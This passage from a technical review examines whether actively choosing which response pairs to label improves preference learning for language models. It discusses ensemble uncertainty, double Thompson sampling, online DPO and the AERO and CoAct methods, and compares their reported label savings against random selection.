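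| Answers the model gives | Value of a random label | Gain with 16 samples | Gain with 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, and another in 0.1% of samples | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| One answer, and another in 1% of samples | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| One answer, and another in 10% of samples | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Two equally common answers | 5.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Ten equally common answers | 9.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

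With 16 samples, the gain is only 1.1 in both the first and last rows, even though random labels provide very little information in the first row and are already close to the best available in the last. Selection helps most in the rows between, where different answers are rare enough that random pairs miss them but common enough that the pool contains them.

Widening the pool would distinguish the two explanations. If the pool is too uniform, drawing more samples should increase the gain, and adding answers from other models should also make random labels more informative. If the pool is already varied, neither change should make much difference. A uniform pool would become varied if widened enough, so the gain could rise and then fall.

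Melikidze and colleagues varied the pool of models in an experiment with DRTS and DPO. The average improvement was 0.112 with all 30 models, 0.073 with the 15 smallest and only 0.017 with the 15 largest. A pool of the five largest and five smallest models reached 0.090. The largest models probably all gave good answers, which left DRTS few pairs with a large difference in quality to choose from. Active selection from the 15 largest models did worse than random selection from all 30, which improved the score by 0.046.

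A pool can therefore be too uniform for this method, and its composition can matter more than the selection rule. But the experiment didn't include random selection within the smaller pools, so it can't show whether a wider pool increased the method's gain over random selection or improved training equally under both. Repeating it with random selection in each pool, preferably with a reward model as well as DPO, would show which.

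The original negative results are weaker evidence of how much completions differ. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, random selection often produced high win rates, which is more consistent with varied completions than with similar ones, although win rates also depend on the judge. Gleave and Irving's reward models stayed fairly inaccurate even after training on the full dataset, so the average label was evidently not very informative. However, noise in the labels could explain this as well as similarity between the summaries could.

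### Choosing prompts and choosing completions

A selector can choose which prompts to ask about, which completions of a prompt to compare, or both. Asghari et al. and Melikidze et al. take the prompts as given, select one pair of completions for each, and leave the choice of prompts to future work. Gleave and Irving's 16 candidates usually came from different Reddit posts, so their selection rules mostly chose among prompts. Muldrew et al. generated only two completions per prompt, so choosing a pair also meant choosing the prompt.

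Letting a selector choose prompts matters because some prompts offer no useful comparison. If all 16 answers to an easy mathematics problem are correct and use the same method, a selector that can choose prompts would skip the problem, but one restricted to it has to waste a label.

The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how much choosing prompts and choosing completions could each contribute. Suppose the overall average informativeness is 1, the average for each prompt's pairs has a standard deviation of 0.4 across prompts, and pairs from the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.3 around their own average. With perfect scores and 100 candidates at each step, choosing only completions gives a gain of about 1.75, choosing only prompts gives about 2, and choosing the best prompt and then its best pair gives about 2.75. An experiment with fixed prompts could therefore find a small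 gain even if informativeness varied a lot across all possible comparisons.

Prompt selection needs a measure of how much the answers differ in content. Oh and colleagues' entropy rule also favours prompts for which the same content can be worded in many ways. Karouzos and colleagues' measurements suggest this is a serious weakness after post-training, since wording can become more varied while meaning becomes less varied. The distance between the answers' embeddings, or an ensemble's disagreement about which answer is better, should be less sensitive to wording.

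Choosing prompts also changes which requests the reward model learns about. A rule that keeps choosing prompts whose candidate answers differ widely could collect many labels on poems and few on factual questions, even if users mostly ask factual questions. A variety term like that of Melo and colleagues would help limit this.

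## The largest gains reported for language models and what they are compared with

Two Google DeepMind studies report that a language model can reach the same quality with about a tenth of the usual labels. These savings far exceed the 1.5-fold gain that Melo and colleagues found on Reddit summaries, and they are the strongest evidence that active selection still helps with language models. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) kept the language model fixed and compared ways of choosing its responses for labelling. The tenfold saving in the other study, by Asghari and colleagues, comes partly from changes to the training procedure.

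### An ensemble that starts out disagreeing

Both studies estimate uncertainty with an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input z besides the text and can give the same text a different reward for each value of z. Each value therefore acts as one plausible reward model. The version used by Asghari and colleagues works in four steps:

1. The backbone, which is the language model without its output layer, converts a prompt and a response into a last-layer embedding.
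2. A small network called the main head turns this embedding into a single reward estimate, which the algorithm uses to train the language model.
3. A hundred further heads read the same embedding. Each adds the outputs of two small networks. One, the prior network, keeps its random initial weights permanently, and the other learns from the labels.
4. For every pair among 16 responses, the hundred heads each predict the probability that a person would prefer the first. The algorithm asks about the pair for which these predictions have the highest variance.

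The prior networks keep the heads' predictions different where labels are missing. Suppose that, for one pair of responses, one head's prior network gives a reward difference of +1 and another's gives −1. If labels on similar pairs indicate a difference of 2, the trainable networks learn to add 1 and 3, and both heads predict the same preference. Without such labels, the trainable networks may add almost nothing. The heads then give preference probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and the pair gets a high score. The ensemble of Gleave and Irving also began with random output layers, but its design did not preserve their differences during training.

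Dwaracherla and colleagues get a similar effect without separate prior networks by penalizing each head for moving away from its initial weights. The penalty weakens as labels accumulate, much as a Bayesian prior loses influence.

The heads in both designs share one backbone, so their disagreement can't reveal a distinction that the embedding leaves out, as in BAL-PM. Asghari and colleagues train the backbone through the main head but freeze it while training the other hundred heads. They leave uncertainty about the backbone's deeper layers to future work.

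### Tenfold savings with a fixed language model

The 2024 study used Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, to generate 100 responses to each prompt, and the algorithm chose two of them to be labeled. The reward model was an ensemble of ten small heads on Nano's fixed embeddings. To test a reward model, Dwaracherla and colleagues used it to pick the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, then measured how often that response would beat an ordinary one from Nano. A larger reward model, built from Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's human comparisons, supplied the labels and scored the results.

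They compared four rules, averaging over five random seeds:

- Passive exploration labels two random responses, so it is random selection.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with a high predicted reward and uses no uncertainty estimate.
- Infomax labels the pair with the highest variance in predicted preference.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one head at random and takes its favourite response, then draws again until it finds a head with a different favourite. After 30 failed attempts it takes a random second response.

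Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth of the labels to match the win rate that random selection reached with 30,000. The saving seemed to grow with the number of labels, though the researchers call their curves inconclusive on this point.

When the simulator labelled the same comparison twice, the two answers agreed only about 62% of the time. By the earlier noise calculation, this limits the gain for an even pool to 0.5/(1 − 0.62), or about 1.3. The gain of 10 can exceed that limit because the limit applies to a reward model that has to rank typical pairs, and this one had to find the best of 100 responses. Only one in 495 random pairs has both responses in the top five. Double Thompson sampling favours such pairs from the start, so its labels concern the choices that decide the win rate. As with the rare feature in the lopsided pool, the gain can be large because the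 test depends on comparisons that random selection seldom makes.

The way the researchers stored labels may also have raised the ratio. Every method trained on a buffer of the 3,200 most recent labels. When double Thompson sampling matched the result that random selection reached with 30,000 labels, it had used roughly 3,000, and all of them were still in the buffer. Random selection had discarded about nine tenths of its labels. Those labels had already influenced the weights, but new random labels mostly replaced old ones instead of enlarging the training set. The win rates had also levelled off, so a small difference in quality corresponded to a large difference in the number of labels. A reward model that kept every random label might therefore have needed far fewer than 30,000.

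The other rules help separate the effect of using uncertainty from the effect of simply favoring good responses. Boltzmann exploration did better than random selection, so part of the improvement required no uncertainty estimate. Double Thompson sampling did much better than Boltzmann exploration. Infomax learned quickly at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest this may be because it keeps selecting responses that earlier labels have already shown to be poor.

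In Melikidze and colleagues' tests, double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection. Their reward models had to judge a broad benchmark instead of picking the best response from the same source, and the rule's success therefore depends on what the reward model is for. Gleave and Irving's test of Thompson sampling didn't measure the search for the best response either.

Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested their uncertainty estimates in a way that calibration can't replace, by scoring the joint probability of several answers, with the same comparison appearing more than once. Suppose half of an ensemble's heads give response A a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%. Their average is 50%, which a single model could also predict. But the ensemble gives four answers in a row for A a probability of about 0.33, while a single model that always predicts 50% gives them 0.06. The ensemble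 can represent the possibility that people consistently prefer A before the labels show whether they do. After 40,000 labels, the ensemble and a single reward model predicted individual answers about equally well, but the ensemble predicted joint answers much better.

This supports the idea that useful uncertainty estimates were available and that poor ones can cause failure elsewhere. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the researchers didn't run double Thompson sampling with a less reliable ensemble. They did vary the number of heads and found little improvement beyond ten, which makes it less likely that ensembles of thousands, as Gleave and Irving proposed, are necessary.

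### Separating selection from online training

Asghari and colleagues extended the approach to a language model that learns as the labels arrive. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, already fine-tuned on example responses, and used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback simulated the human labeler. It chose between each pair of responses at random, according to their Bradley-Terry probability, so the labels contained noise. They used the same simulator to measure the win rate against the initial model on 1,000 separate prompts.

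The study compares four training procedures:

| Procedure | Which model writes the responses | How it picks the pair to label |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The initial model throughout | Two random samples |
| Periodic | A model retrained after every 25,600 labels | Two random samples |
| Online | The current model, updated after every 64 labels | Two at random from 16 samples |
| Information-directed | The current model, updated after every 64 labels | The highest-variance pair from 16 samples |

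The information-directed procedure needed fewer than 20,000 labels to reach a win rate that the offline procedure needed more than 200,000 to reach. Only the last two rows differ in selection rule while keeping roughly the same training procedure, so the evidence about selection is the gap between their curves rather than the tenfold saving.

The two advantages multiply. For example, if the online procedure needed 50,000 labels for the same win rate, online training would account for a factor of 4 and selection for a factor of 2.5. If it needed 25,000, selection would account for a factor of only 1.25. Asghari and colleagues plot both curves but calculate label savings only against the offline procedure. Their conclusion that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration "each offer enormous gains" implies a substantial gap, but they don't give its size in labels.

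One of online training's own advantages is that, as the language model improves, the reward model can learn from the kind of text the language model now produces. The periodic procedure also refreshes the responses, but only after collecting its first 25,600 labels. By then, the information-directed procedure has already passed the target in the headline comparison.

The online procedure also includes a correction that prevents a late collapse in performance. Let p be the predicted probability that response Y beats response Y′. Training then changes the probability of writing Y in proportion to

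p − 1/2 + ε

where ε is a small positive constant. With p at 0.7 and no constant, the signal is +0.2 for the better response and −0.2 for the worse one. If ε is 0.05, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15. Without this nudge, the win rate eventually fell sharply, and avoiding the fall by stopping early or learning more slowly gave worse results. None of this involves choosing which comparison to label, yet it contributes to the tenfold figure.

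Even the comparison between online and information-directed training varies more than the choice of pairs to label. The online reward model has a linear output, while the information-directed one has a main head with two hidden layers. This probably matters little, since Asghari and colleagues found that such a head did not improve the other procedures. The labelled pairs are also used to train the language model directly. In the online procedure, they make up a quarter of the pairs used in each policy update, and the rest consist of responses with high and low predicted rewards. The information-directed procedure trains in a similar way, so its high-variance pairs may improve the language model partly because their responses differ more, and not only because their labels improve the reward model.

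The choice of infomax's score is surprising given its poor later results in the 2024 study. Online training may explain it. With a fixed language model, the 100 candidates always include many poor responses, and infomax can keep selecting them for labeling. As the language model improves, poor responses become rarer among its samples, so even a rule that ignores quality selects mostly good ones.

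Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving, which is an extrapolation and not a measurement. They fit each win-rate curve with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and the constants a and b differ between procedures. If two fitted curves have exponents b₁ and b₂, the labels the slower one needs grow as n^(b₁/b₂). The projection says that a million actively chosen labels would match a billion offline ones. Combined with the match between 20,000 and 200,000, this implies an exponent ratio of about 2.2. With a ratio of 1.8 the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold, and with 2.5 it would be about 3,500-fold. The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%, while the study had only 200,000 training prompts and offline training might level off well before a billion labels. In any case, the projection compares against offline training,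 so it inherits every difference between the first and last rows of the table.

The study's evidence about causes is most useful as a counterexample. Its language model had strong pretraining, all 16 candidates came from that model, and the simulated answers were noisy. If selection contributed as much as the researchers conclude, none of these conditions is enough to remove the gain. The result fits the claim that unreliable uncertainty estimates caused earlier failures, but the study can't confirm that claim without testing an ordinary ensemble in the same procedure. Compared with Gleave and Irving's experiment, it used a larger model, fresh responses and simulated labels, and it tested the trained language model instead of the reward model's accuracy. Any of these changes might explain the different outcome.

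The simulator also labels responses using one fixed reward function, while real labelers differ in taste. Zhou and Biyik found that the benefit of selection disappeared in their control tasks when crowd workers replaced the simulated teacher. Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than Gemma so that its preferences would be hard to learn, but this doesn't reproduce disagreement between people. They also state that they don't intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

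### A random control within online DPO

In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) provide a closer comparison with the negative result of Oh and colleagues. They also trained with online DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, but chose prompts by ensemble disagreement instead of the variety of the model's answers. For each prompt, the language model writes 20 responses and each head of the ensemble votes for the one it scores highest. If the votes are widely spread, the judge labels a pair of responses. Otherwise the algorithm trains the language model on the ensemble's prediction, which requires no new label.

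The table compares ordinary online DPO, which labels random pairs, with AERO at its first and final checkpoints. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of instruction following. The numbers in brackets are label counts.

| Language model | Online DPO, final | AERO, first | AERO, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9 (64,000) | 13.6 (6,800) | 15.3 (31,500) |
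| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.8 (64,000) | 10.0 (5,700) | 11.7 (27,300) |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.5 (38,400) | 40.6 (6,600) | 44.4 (18,300) |

On Qwen and the larger Llama model, AERO's first checkpoint scores slightly higher than online DPO's final score while using between a sixth and a ninth as many labels. AERO also trains on thousands of predicted labels, so these savings don't come from selection alone. The results also come from single runs, except for AERO's final scores on the two smaller models. Compared with SEA, an earlier method that combines an ensemble with predicted labels, AERO's final score is clearly better only on Qwen. On the other two models, the differences are too small to show which method is better, although AERO uses about a third fewer labels.

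Singhal and colleagues ran a better test of selection on the smaller Llama model, with three seeds. Their control sent the same share of prompts to the judge but picked them at random. Choosing by disagreement gave a higher average win rate at every number of labels the two methods had in common, and a larger area under the curve in all three runs. Random selection can therefore be beaten in online DPO even when the language model has strong pretraining and writes its own candidates.

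However, the control doesn't show that the chosen labels were more informative, because some of AERO's advantage may come from avoiding wrong predicted labels. When the control sends an easy prompt to the judge, it leaves a difficult one to the ensemble, whose predictions are less reliable on difficult prompts. An additional control without any predicted labels would separate the two effects.

The judge in these experiments always gives the same answer to the same comparison, so neither method faces ordinary labelling noise. AERO also discards pairs about which its heads are close to undecided on average. Disabling this filter made little difference, but a noise-free judge can settle even a close comparison with one answer, so the experiment can't show how much the filter would help with people. Singhal and colleagues leave noisy feedback to future work.

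### Predicted labels and reasoning tasks

*ActiveDPO* (2026) is meant to address another weakness of simple heads on fixed embeddings. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) write in *COACT* that ActiveDPO's selection rule allows for nonlinear rewards and uses the language model itself to represent the reward. This could capture distinctions that a linear head misses. Xu, Parmar and colleagues suspect the rule may be less effective on complex reasoning, and object that it leaves most of the unlabelled data unused.

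CoAct combines labels for selected pairs with answers that the language model checks itself. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, and the algorithm treats one with the most common final answer as preferred and one with the least common answer as rejected. It sends a judge the pairs from problems where the eight solutions show little agreement, along with some high-agreement pairs whose problems look unlike those already verified. On school mathematics, the preference was wrong in 83% of the high-agreement pairs sent to the judge. The remaining high-agreement pairs become training data without a label from the judge, and the model also generates new problems similar to ones it has solved.

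Xu and colleagues collected 300 labels in each of four rounds from GPT-5, which also saw the correct answers. The table gives accuracy in percent after the last round. "Uncertainty" combines the entropy of the model's answers with uncertainty about which answer is better. "Selection only" is CoAct without self-labelled or invented data. The researchers tested this version only on Llama.

| Model and task | Random | Uncertainty | CoAct, selection only | Full CoAct |
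|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, school mathematics | 34.6 | 39.4 | 36.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama3-8B, competition mathematics | 12.1 | 13.1 | 12.0 | 14.5 |
| Llama3-8B, physics | 9.6 | 14.9 | 13.5 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | 93.6 | 94.6 | – | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | 70.9 | 70.2 | – | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, physics | 44.1 | 52.5 | – | 54.0 |

Full CoAct beats random selection by 1.3 to 9.8 points, but only part of that margin comes from selection. On Llama, selection contributes 1.8 of the 9.0 points in school mathematics, nothing in competition mathematics and 3.9 of the 6.4 points in physics. The rest comes from extra training data that the random baseline lacks.

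The uncertainty rule gives clearer evidence about the effect of selection because it uses only judged pairs. It beat random selection in five of the six cases and CoAct's own selection in all three cases where both results are available. By interpolation, it needed about 800 labels to match 1,200 random ones in school mathematics on Llama, a 1.5-fold gain, and about 400 in physics on Qwen, a threefold gain. The results table has no error estimates, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

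Xu and colleagues attribute this baseline to Muldrew and colleagues but describe it as choosing pairs with low confidence in the preference, whereas the original rule favours confident pairs. The reversed rule makes sense for problems with a known answer. If the judge can reliably tell a right solution from a wrong one, a 50% prediction usually means that the model has something to learn, but for summaries it may only mean that people disagree. The reversed rule's success on reasoning tasks is consistent with label noise causing failure on summaries, but the study did not test the same problems with unreliable labels.

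In school mathematics, the best and worst selection methods differed by 9.0 points on Llama but only 1.3 on Qwen. Xu and colleagues also suggest from this that selection matters less for stronger models, but the smaller difference on Qwen looks more like an effect of scores near 100% than evidence that strong pretraining makes selection unnecessary. Full CoAct left about 20% fewer errors than random selection on Qwen and 14% fewer on Llama. In competition mathematics and physics, the methods differed by more percentage points on Qwen than on Llama.
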